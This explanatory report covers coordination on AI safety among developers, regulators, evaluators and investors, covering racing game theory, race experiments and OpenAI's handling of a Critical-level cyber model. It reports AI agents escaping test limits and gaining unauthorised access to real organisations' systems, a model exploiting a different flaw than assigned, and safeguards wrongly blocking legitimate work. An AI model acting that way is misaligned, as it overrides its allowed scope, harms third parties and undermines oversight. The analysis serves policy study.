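# Coordination across sectors for AI safety: how research, deployment and governance interact

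## Who decides how safe an AI system is?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them, because they malfunction, or because they act in ways their operators cannot control. Part of that effort is technical, and the rest consists of decisions by organisations, such as how long a company tests a system before selling it, what a government requires the company to disclose, and how much a hospital lets the system do without a person watching. The people making these decisions have different goals and knowledge, and each decision affects later ones. Coordination across sectors is the attempt to make these decisions compatible.

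Most of the debate concerns general-purpose models, which can write text, program computers and operate other software, and especially frontier models, the most capable of these at a given time. A small number of companies train frontier models. In September 2026 the heads of several of those companies said publicly that models were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) start from that admission in *Who Can Say No?*. They distinguish the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, and find that different groups hold these and that no structure connects them.

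### The actors and their incentives

A developer is a company that trains general-purpose models. A downstream firm adapts a developer's model for a particular use, such as sorting insurance claims. Legislators write binding rules and regulators enforce them. Some governments also run AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, that test models and give advice but usually cannot impose penalties. Independent evaluators, who belong to neither the developer nor the state, assess models or company practices. The table gives each actor's usual position, though individual cases differ.

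| Actor | Controls | Knows | Gains from | Loses if a system causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, tests, safeguards, release date | Training data, test results, internal incidents | Capable products, early release, investment | Customers, reputation, lawsuits |
| Downstream firm | Permissions and uses inside its own product | Its users and its sector, little about training | Cheaper or better service | Customers, working operations, lawsuits |
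| Legislators and regulators | Legal duties and penalties | What companies must report, plus press and expert advice | Votes, budgets, local industry | Office, public trust |
| Government AI institute | Its own tests and advice | Results for models it can reach | Expertise, continued access | Credibility |
| Independent evaluator | Its questions and its published findings | What the developer lets it see | Access, funding, a name for accuracy | Credibility |
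| Academic researcher | Choice of problem, publication | Released models, published methods | Publications, grants | Little directly |
| Investor | Capital | Accounts and declared risks | Growth in company value | At most the stake |
| Customer | Whether to buy | Price and visible performance | A useful service | Money, data, sometimes much more |

Knowing about a risk does not always deter investors. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. In its prospectus, the company had warned of cyberattacks, biological weapons and powerful systems escaping human control, as The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) noted. Buyers could read these warnings and still find the shares attractive, because shareholders can lose only what they invested,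 however large the damage to everyone else.

*Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) models public officials' choices as a game in which regulators drift towards inaction as enforcement grows more expensive, and towards oversight as inaction does more damage to their reputation. The result comes from assumed payoffs rather than observations of real regulators, but the direction is plausible. Legislators who want to act may also lack the votes. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, argues for stronger rules and reports that four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if development slows. He still expects a presidential veto to be an obstacle, since overriding one takes 67 senators and 290 representatives.

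Government AI institutes have expertise but no power to compel companies. At a remote meeting that President Macron convened on 9 November 2026, the British and Japanese prime ministers both pointed to their countries' institutes. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a text there supporting independent assessments and better incident reporting. The French communiqué included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

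### One model, from training to use

Suppose a Californian developer trains a model called Heron. During training, the company chooses the data, the computing budget and the behaviour it rewards. Outside the company, investors influence this stage only through money they have already committed, researchers through methods they have published, and legislators through statutes already in force. Much of what determines the model's safety is decided before release. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations the company ran and which incidents it classed as minor.

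The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer uses its own model inside the company, often before any public release. Heron's makers let it write code, run experiments and launch training runs for its successor. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why this stage deserves more attention than it gets. Companies often run internal versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and give them access that no outside customer would receive. Regulators can learn about a public product from user complaints, press coverage and inspection by rivals, but they learn about an internal one only what the company chooses or is obliged to tell them.

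The obligations were limited when Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules in January 2026. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of internal use, but it doesn't define key terms that trigger its requirements, such as "extensively", and has no mechanism for independent verification. A proposed federal act would allow enforcement only after a company released a system externally. The European Union's AI Act probably covers internal use, though it exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research. The provider judges which changes are material enough to require a new assessment.

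Evaluation means structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards work. In practice it overlaps with every other stage. Heron's developer tests the model and may invite a government institute or an independent evaluator to do the same. The company's safety framework is its published policy on which results trigger which safeguards. A bad result can delay release if the framework calls for a delay and the company follows it. Outside evaluators can warn of problems, but they cannot stop the company unless a contract or a law gives them that power. Their results also become outdated quickly because a company can keep retraining an internal system and connecting it to new tools, so a test from March may describe Heron poorly by June.

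After Heron's release, academic researchers can probe it, customers can refuse it, and regulators start to receive incident reports. These are due within 15 days under SB 53 and within 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. American federal measures remain largely voluntary, according to Tam's guide for businesses, *United States*, while Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. California still lacks much authority, as its proposals of 18 November 2026 show. Governor Newsom's expert group recommended state baseline standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successor. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) also reports that Newsom had recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework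 for independent verification organisations and may fill part of the gap in SB 53.

Finally, an insurer builds Heron into its claims department. The insurer never saw the training data, but it can limit what Heron can access, keep a way to switch it off, and write safety and reporting duties into its contract with the developer. Tam recommends steps like these. A person whose claim Heron wrongly rejects did not choose the model and may have had no say in the insurer's settings. As the model moves from training to use, more people can influence how safe it is, but each can change less.

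### How one decision changes another

Feedback occurs when one actor's decision changes another's next decision. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) borrows from the systems theorist Donella Meadows to distinguish two kinds of feedback loop. Balancing loops push a system back towards a stable state, while reinforcing loops enlarge an initial change.

An example of correction came in the summer of 2026, when one company's disclosure led a competitor to look for the same fault and find it. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped the limits of their tests and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it found three incidents, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations.

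Competition over speed makes errors worse. If one developer cuts its testing short to release early, its rival risks falling behind and has reason to cut testing too. The first developer then has less reason to restore the testing it cut. Large spending commitments add to the pressure because they are hard to pay for at a slower pace. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

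In *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues tried to diagram and simulate the whole set of loops. A system-dynamics model consists of quantities that accumulate, flows that raise or lower them, and settings that a user can adjust. In their model, each advance in AI capability makes the next one easier and attracts investment. Safety research benefits from the same advances and competes with them for influence. Present harms and fear of future ones increase public grievance, which leads to regulation that limits capability. Activists speed up the move from grievance to regulation, and vested interests obstruct it.

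A smaller companion model isolates the condition under which limits ever catch up. One pair of equations that behaves as they describe is

dC/dt = a(C − L) and dL/dt = b(C − L),

where C is capability, L is the level of the limits on it, a is the rate at which unchecked capability drives further growth, and b is the rate at which society turns the gap between them into new limits. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap grows at the rate a − b. If b is below a, capability grows exponentially. If the two are equal, it grows in a straight line. If b exceeds a, capability levels off, after rising by a/(b − a) times the starting gap. With a at 0.5 a year and b at 1, the further rise equals the starting gap; with b at 0.6 it is five times as large. Limits that respond only slightly faster than the threshold therefore still permit a great deal of growth.

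The full model is not very reliable as a forecast. It measures everything on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for full artificial general intelligence, and many of its assumptions fail at that point. It represents rare, high-profile disasters as a smooth "incident rate", although a single disaster may be what prompts a parliament to act. It also assumes that regulation restrains capability once it is in place. WillPetillo and colleagues revised the logic whenever an output looked implausible to them, and they have not yet varied the settings systematically to see which results still hold. They regard the diagram as the main product, which seems right because a reader who disagrees can point to the arrow they think is wrong.

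### Why private incentives fall short

Four terms from economics describe what goes wrong in these loops. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Suppose another month of testing would cost Heron's developer $40 million in lost sales and prevent $100 million of expected harm. The developer would bear only $10 million of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. If the lost sales are the only cost of waiting, society would gain $60 million from the delay, but the developer would lose $30 million, so it releases now.

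A public good is something people can use whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A published test for detecting models that hide their abilities from examiners would be a public good. If the test costs $10 million to devise and is worth $4 million to each of five developers, they would all gain by splitting the cost equally, but none would gain by paying for it alone.

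In a collective-action problem, each actor does what is best for itself, and all of them end up worse off than if they had chosen jointly. For example, two developers may both prefer that they each test for three months rather than one, yet each does better by testing for one month whatever the other does. Formal models of racing, covered later in this report, describe when this happens.

Information asymmetry means that one party knows facts that others need to judge it. The developer knows what Heron did in its internal tests, but the insurer and the regulator do not. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) adds that the regulator usually has to prove non-compliance, while trade secrecy protects much of the evidence, so the regulator must infer a model's conduct from a finite set of trials. If a model completes a thousand independent trials without a failure, the regulator can rule out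 only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A model with that result that answers ten million requests a day could still fail about 30,000 times a day.

Publishing more information helps with only part of this problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares it to the market for used cars, where buyers who cannot see quality will not pay for it. Audits are valuable in such a market because they are costly to fake. But when most of the harm falls on outsiders, a developer and a customer may still agree to a harmful deal even if both are fully informed. The same work concludes that liability, the legal duty to pay for damage, has to supply the missing incentive to prevent that harm.

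### Who is responsible and who is exposed

The split between those who decide and those who suffer also appears in expert opinion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put the question to 272 specialists from 37 countries in a Delphi study, a method in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's ratings and reasons in between. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. Participants rated seven types of actor on five-point scales for 24 risks, skipping risks outside their expertise. For responsibility and exposure, the team counted a consensus when at least 90 per cent of answers lay within one point of the median and a majority sat on the median itself. (The methods section sets that majority at more than 60 per cent, the supplement at more than 50.)

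For nearly every risk, the median expert rated general-purpose developers 4 or 5 for responsibility, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similar scores. AI users, and non-users affected by AI decisions, scored 4 or 5 for exposure but at most 3 (moderate) for responsibility. Developers scored 3 or 4 for exposure, mainly through lawsuits, reputation and regulation. Suppliers of computing power and data were rated the least exposed, typically at 2.

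Some participants disagreed. One compared AI to a knife and argued that a general-purpose tool cannot be both harmless and useful, so more of the responsibility belongs with the user. Saeri and colleagues treat such disputes as largely about values, which more data will not settle. Their scale also combines who ought to act, who can act and whose inaction allows the harm, so a high score for governments does not show that governments have the means to act. Few panel members came from the groups the panel held responsible. Of the 227 whose type of employer the study lists, 9 worked at a frontier AI company and 12 in government. Investors and independent evaluators had no category of their own.

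The people exposed to a risk are normally not the ones responsible for managing it, just as airline passengers do not inspect engines. In aviation and medicine, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability press the responsible parties to act, but Saeri and colleagues judge the equivalents for AI to be new or missing. The experts ranked competition between developers and between states among the most severe risks. They estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that it leads to catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if current practice continues, and about a 7 per cent chance if companies and governments take cost-effective precautions. These figures average the beliefs of people who chose to work on AI risk, and a different panel might well give lower ones.

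## Why do companies race when they fear the same disaster?

A disaster that would ruin every developer should give each of them a reason to be careful. But being careful slows a company down, and it may then lose to a rival. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman combined both considerations in one model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and later researchers have kept extending it.

In the model, several teams compete to build a transformative AI system, one powerful enough to permanently change most of society. A team's capability is how fast it could build the system without precautions. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. A winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 40 per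 cent chance of avoiding disaster.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate the payoffs in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's victory as bad as the disaster.

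### A lead divided by enmity

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford while still winning, which is the runner-up's safety plus the lead:

s₁ = s₂ + Δ.

The runner-up can overtake by trimming its own safety a little further. It gains from this as long as winning at safety s₂ is worth more than losing to a leader at safety s₁, that is, as long as s₂ > (1 − e)s₁. The undercutting therefore stops at s₂ = (1 − e)s₁. Putting this into the first equation gives s₁ = Δ/e, and since safety cannot exceed 1,

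leader's safety = min(1, Δ/e),

which is the formula that Bova and colleagues report.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. The runner-up's safety is 0.2, which leaves it indifferent between winning and losing, because winning would bring a 20 per cent chance of the whole prize and losing brings a 40 per cent chance of half of it. If enmity falls to 0.2 and the lead stays the same, the leader chooses full safety. If the lead shrinks to 0.02 and enmity stays at 0.5, the leader's safety falls to 0.04 and disaster is almost certain, however capable the two teams are.

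Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, which lowers enmity by making the winner give part of any enormous profit to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and the other teams mind those causes only a fifth as much as they would mind a disaster, an enmity of 0.5 has the same effect as one of about 0.28. The leader's safety in the example then rises from 0.4 to 0.72. This assumes that the winner pays, which may be hard to enforce against a company that has just become extraordinarily powerful.

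Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams can face more danger when they know more about their position in the race. For example, two teams might have an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, neither can tell whether a small cut in safety would decide the race or be wasted, and that doubt restrains both. In equilibrium, the safety level is 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent.

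If the teams have full information, the winner's safety is twice its lead, which exceeds 0.5 only when the lead exceeds 0.25. That happens in a quarter of races. In the other three quarters, the teams see that they are close and each cuts safety further, which raises the average risk across all races to 67 per cent. Full information therefore makes races with a large lead safer but close races more dangerous. With five teams in the same setting, the average risk is 83 per cent.

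Each company makes only one move here, so none can respond to a rival's slowdown by slowing down too. Companies that propose restraint hope for that response.

### When rivals can watch and respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Above it, both companies face a common hazard, the yearly rate at which a disaster strikes and permanently ends both companies' profits. A pause does not remove this danger at once, because a model already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up.

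A company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If the two advance together, each company's profit grows at α − β. Racing means both go at full speed forever. Pacing means a leader waits for the threshold and lets its rival catch up, then both advance with the threshold at speed g.

Suppose net profit growth α − β is 0.10 a year at full speed, the safety speed is 0.5 and the discount rate is 0.15. Under joint pacing, profits grow at half speed, 0.05 a year, with no risk, so each company is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10, times its current annual profit. Under joint racing, profits grow at 0.10 a year, but a constant hazard h reduces the value of future profits as a higher discount rate would, so each company is worth 1/(0.05 + h) times its current annual profit. The two values are equal when h is 0.05. If h is higher, both companies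 would rather pace together than race together.

That comparison assumes that they move together, and a company deciding alone has to consider what its rival will do. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria, sets of strategies from which neither company gains by departing alone. They find two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β), and upper cutoff = (1 − g)α.

The lower cutoff is 0.05 in the example, as before. A company that races forever sets the frontier by itself, so whatever its rival does, it faces the same hazard as under joint racing and earns at least as much. If companies do better under joint racing than under joint pacing, they therefore can't sustain a promise to pace. Once the hazard is above 0.05, pacing becomes an equilibrium, but racing remains one too until the hazard passes the upper cutoff, which is 0.15 if α is 0.30 and β is 0.20.

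| Constant hazard (a year) | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 10 | 12.5 | Only racing |
| 0.08 | 10 | 7.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 10 | 4 | Only pacing |

In the middle row, both companies know they would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a leader on the safety threshold slows until its rival, which never slows, catches up. The leader gets a short period of safety but loses its lead for good, and ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start. A leader gains from slowing briefly against a rival that will never reciprocate only if the hazard is above the upper cutoff.

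Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs because pacing sacrifices less growth when the permitted speed is closer to full speed. If the threshold moves at 0.8 rather than 0.5, the cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.06, so a hazard of 0.08 now rules out permanent racing. Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, which tends to raise the cutoffs, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that this effect is weaker under their assumptions about the hazard. In their model, the threshold advances at the same rate no matter how much anyone spends on safety research. Pacing also doesn't follow from every starting point, because a leader already far above the threshold may decide that waiting means giving up too much and keep going.

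In the analysis so far, each company sees exactly how capable its rival is, but real developers can see only one another's released products, not the internal models behind them. When Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and revealing it, a company can accelerate in secret for the length of the delay and keep the resulting lead after its rival finds out and starts racing. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.06, their formula implies that pacing survives only if the delay is no longer than about one year. At a hazard of 0.12, it survives a delay of more than nine years, because a secret lead is worth less when the disaster is more likely to end it. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails even with no delay, and at or above the upper cutoff it survives any delay. Between the cutoffs, companies could benefit from letting independent evaluators work inside them and report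 progress before release.

Information about rivals helps here because companies can respond to what they see. Sprinting is less attractive to a company that knows a rival will detect it and respond. In Armstrong's model, information made close races worse because each company could choose only once, so its only response to learning that a rival was close behind was to cut corners.

Even so, quicker detection has a drawback. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) examines that situation. In this version of the model, stopping is permanent, and the danger comes from developing a new capability rather than from having it, so the danger ends once both companies stop.

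If two companies can each immediately see when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, the race ends no later than the point where another step would raise a company's profit by a smaller percentage than it raises the hazard, even if its rival goes no further. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. The race also goes at least as far as a monopolist would take the technology. Eliminating competition would therefore remove only part of the risk, because a single profit-seeking company would also accept some of it.

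If each company thinks its rival may never stop, the outcome depends on trust. When trust is low, both race until the disaster arrives. When it is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. In the middle range either outcome is possible, and faster detection can do harm at first, because a company that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still.

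### How much slower would a common rule be?

These papers establish which outcomes are possible, but not how large the difference between them might be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate it. In its model, three companies each decide what share of their computing power to spend on capability research during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies get through this period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule, a limit that binds every competing developer at once.

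Companies that race and companies under a common rule differ in how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before they accept it. Under a common rule, companies weigh the whole danger against the loss from waiting, which is the discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month. They accept a month's delay if it lowers the accumulated hazard by at least that much. A racing company requires a reduction of 8.3 per cent, for two reasons.

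One reason is an externality. Each company counts only a third of the harm its research causes because the rest falls on its two rivals, which triples the hurdle to 0.75 per cent. The other reason is a contest for commercial leadership, which adds 7.5 percentage points to the hurdle. In the model, arriving a year before two evenly matched rivals raises a company's chance of winning that contest from a third to 55 per cent. Under a common rule, all the companies arrive together, so none gains that advantage by hurrying.

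| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

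How much of the gap the contest explains depends on which cause Gan removes first. If Gan removes the contest first, risk falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each company count all the harm from its own research, risk falls to 33 per cent, and the contest explains the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the harm gives three times as much weight to any private gain from speed, including the gain from winning, as a company that counts all of it.

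One company acting alone achieves far less than a rule for all. If it drops to the 0.06 per cent share, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, and this reduction is about 27 per cent of what the common rule would achieve. Extra safety work also achieves far less without a limit on speed, for a similar reason. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of computing, the racers move still more into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent. With the same safety share under a common rule, it would be 4 per cent. The White House Accord of September 2026 asks companies for safety audits but does not limit their speed, so it would not slow this race.

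In the model, open source works as well as the common rule if every company publishes each capability finding immediately. No company can then get ahead. Each also has to account for all the danger its research creates, because that research advances everyone else's models too, so they all slow to the coordinated pace. Actual model releases are far from this because companies publish late and keep some research to themselves, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Gan also treats the danger as AI systems pursuing goals of their own, and leaves out criminals who download a published model and misuse it.

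All these figures describe an assumed scenario. The 18 months and the 75 per cent risk are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 75 per cent is that group's judgement. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing on capability research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the companies chose that share. The common rule's 69 months and 6 per cent are results, but they depend on these assumptions and others, such as how quickly safety research reduces danger.

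The results depend heavily on the inputs. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points rather than 69, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44 per cent. If the risk is below about 12 per cent, no contest of any strength makes companies choose the assumed speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, though those answers are not specifically about a full-speed takeoff. The model also leaves out revenue from customers during development, which helps to explain why the ideal research share is so close to zero.

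In Gan's model, companies keep racing at a level of risk that would rule out permanent racing in much of Fudenberg and Koh's model, which has a safety threshold. Each company in Gan's model chooses one research share for the whole period, so it cannot punish a rival for speeding up or reward it for holding back. Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can do both. Which model is more realistic depends on how quickly a real developer would notice that a competitor had sped up, and whether it could still catch up by then.

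### What people do in a race

An equilibrium describes what players do if they each work out their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people actually do. They recruited 471 people online, paired them to play rival companies, and analysed the choices of the 338 who met their criteria, nearly all of whom had finished the task.

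In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. A player who chose Unsafe against a Safe rival earned 2.4 and left the rival with 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

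Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum of 90 per cent than at 60. Instead, players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both groups, with almost no standardised difference between them (Cohen's d = −0.03). In the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, a small to moderate difference (d of about 0.3). Players' appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, did not predict their choices either.

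The payoffs may explain part of this. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize instead of half. Even in the most dangerous group, that choice carries a 10 per cent risk of a setback. Someone who understood the rules perfectly could therefore take that risk without being reckless.

The researchers then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. In the models without interactions between the predictors, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice as after a Safe one. The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. In the fullest model, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third when both players had just chosen Safe (p = 0.048). This effect is no longer statistically significant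 if the model leaves out the player's first move, and it is slightly reversed in the simpler models. When a player's own last choice was Unsafe, the fullest model links being ahead with more risk-taking, so falling behind is at best one influence among several.

The experiment also leaves out the feature that makes AI races worrying, which is that one competitor's recklessness can harm the others. In the experiment, a setback hit only a winner who had taken the risk. The results are modest evidence that people respond to risk-taking by taking risks themselves, but the players had at most £5 in bonuses at stake and no board, investors or colleagues to answer to.

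*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), a companion study, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the models chose Unsafe between 17 per cent (GPT-5-nano) and 83 per cent (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) of the time, compared with 56 per cent for people. Individual people varied widely, while most models kept to a narrow range of behaviour. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often in last place (33 per cent) than in the lead (20 per cent). When the researchers described its company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe less often in last place (50 per cent) than in the lead (63 per cent).

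It isn't clear that language models playing the race understand it. Pham and colleagues tested a small model that wasn't one of the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race in only 37 per cent of tests and the expected payoff in 17 per cent. They call their findings exploratory. The results are a reason to distrust simulations in which language models stand in for companies, but they are little evidence of how companies behave.

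### What if accidents cost customers?

All these models may exaggerate the pressure to cut corners, because real companies can be punished for carelessness before any catastrophe happens. A developer whose system leaks medical records or wrecks a client's database can lose customers to a more careful rival, face lawsuits and struggle to hire, which makes safety partly a selling point.

None of these studies includes customers who leave after an ordinary accident. In Armstrong's model and both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the only accident is a disaster that hits everyone alike. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh do note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies took society's losses into account as well as their own. Gan's catastrophe also destroys every company's stake, and the model has no customer revenue. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment comes closest,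 since only the risk-taker suffered the setback, but they list reputation among the things they left out.

Armstrong's model can include a private penalty with one small change. Suppose that only the winner loses an additional amount k in a disaster. The same undercutting argument then gives a leader's safety of (k + Δ(1 + k))/(k + e), again capped at 1. With the earlier lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, a penalty worth half the prize raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent. The objection is therefore serious, since a penalty that falls only on the careless company can greatly reduce the risk, even in a close race.

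The risk of an accident restrains a company only if the company would bear the loss itself. Customers can punish an accident only if they hear about it and can trace it to the developer, and many of the relevant decisions concern internal models that no customer uses. Customers also reward companies for releasing better products sooner, so a company can lose them by delaying a release as well as by failing visibly. A company that lost everything in a catastrophe would have no customers left to lose, so fear for its reputation should restrain it more from small, frequent failures than from the shared disaster.

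## How do safety research and company decisions shape each other?

A developer has to find out how dangerous its model is before it can choose a level of safety, whereas in the race models a company simply picks one. It does this mostly with its own tests, under rules it wrote itself. Researchers devise a test for a dangerous ability, and the company's safety framework sets a threshold. The result may fall below the threshold, cross it, or come too close to rule out a crossing. The company then adds safeguards or limits access, and someone decides whether these measures are good enough for release. In 2026, OpenAI published an account of each of these steps for a model called GPT-6 Astra.

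### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development, and it sets thresholds called High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a model counts as High in cybersecurity if it can write working remote attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws (zero-days), or if it gives meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants.

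A Critical model can either find zero-days of every severity and turn them into working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only the goal.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before from preliminary results. Without waiting for a firm finding, it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and monitored the model wherever it acted as an agent, including during training. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said that the model had reached the Critical level. It began releasing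 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI needed several kinds of test because the standard ones had become too easy. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent, but may have relied partly on memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from 2024, and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. While working on those, the model found two previously unknown flaws (zero-days).

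OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a browser and an operating system in a laboratory, and supervised without offering ideas. Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some normal protections, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

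Irregular, a security company, tested Astra independently. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included zero-day attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. These results confirm a large jump in ability but not that Astra crossed the threshold. OpenAI's own case relies heavily on one browser and one operating system, which is weak evidence for the "many" in the threshold's wording. That wording left room for judgement, and OpenAI chose the stricter label.

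OpenAI also judged whether its safeguards were sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided. Both worked from an internal report, which the public system card summarizes.

### What the threshold changed

The Critical finding delayed Astra by weeks and had a more lasting effect on who could use which abilities. Defenders use demonstration attacks to check whether a flaw is real. The standard version of Astra completed 2.4 per cent of test requests to write one, while Daybreak Blue, a version for vetted defenders, completed 92 per cent. OpenAI first opened advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to expand access later through Daybreak Blue.

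Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also mistake other customers' legitimate work for misuse or unauthorised behaviour, even when the work had nothing to do with security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but when a downstream firm connects its software to Astra directly, the task stops.

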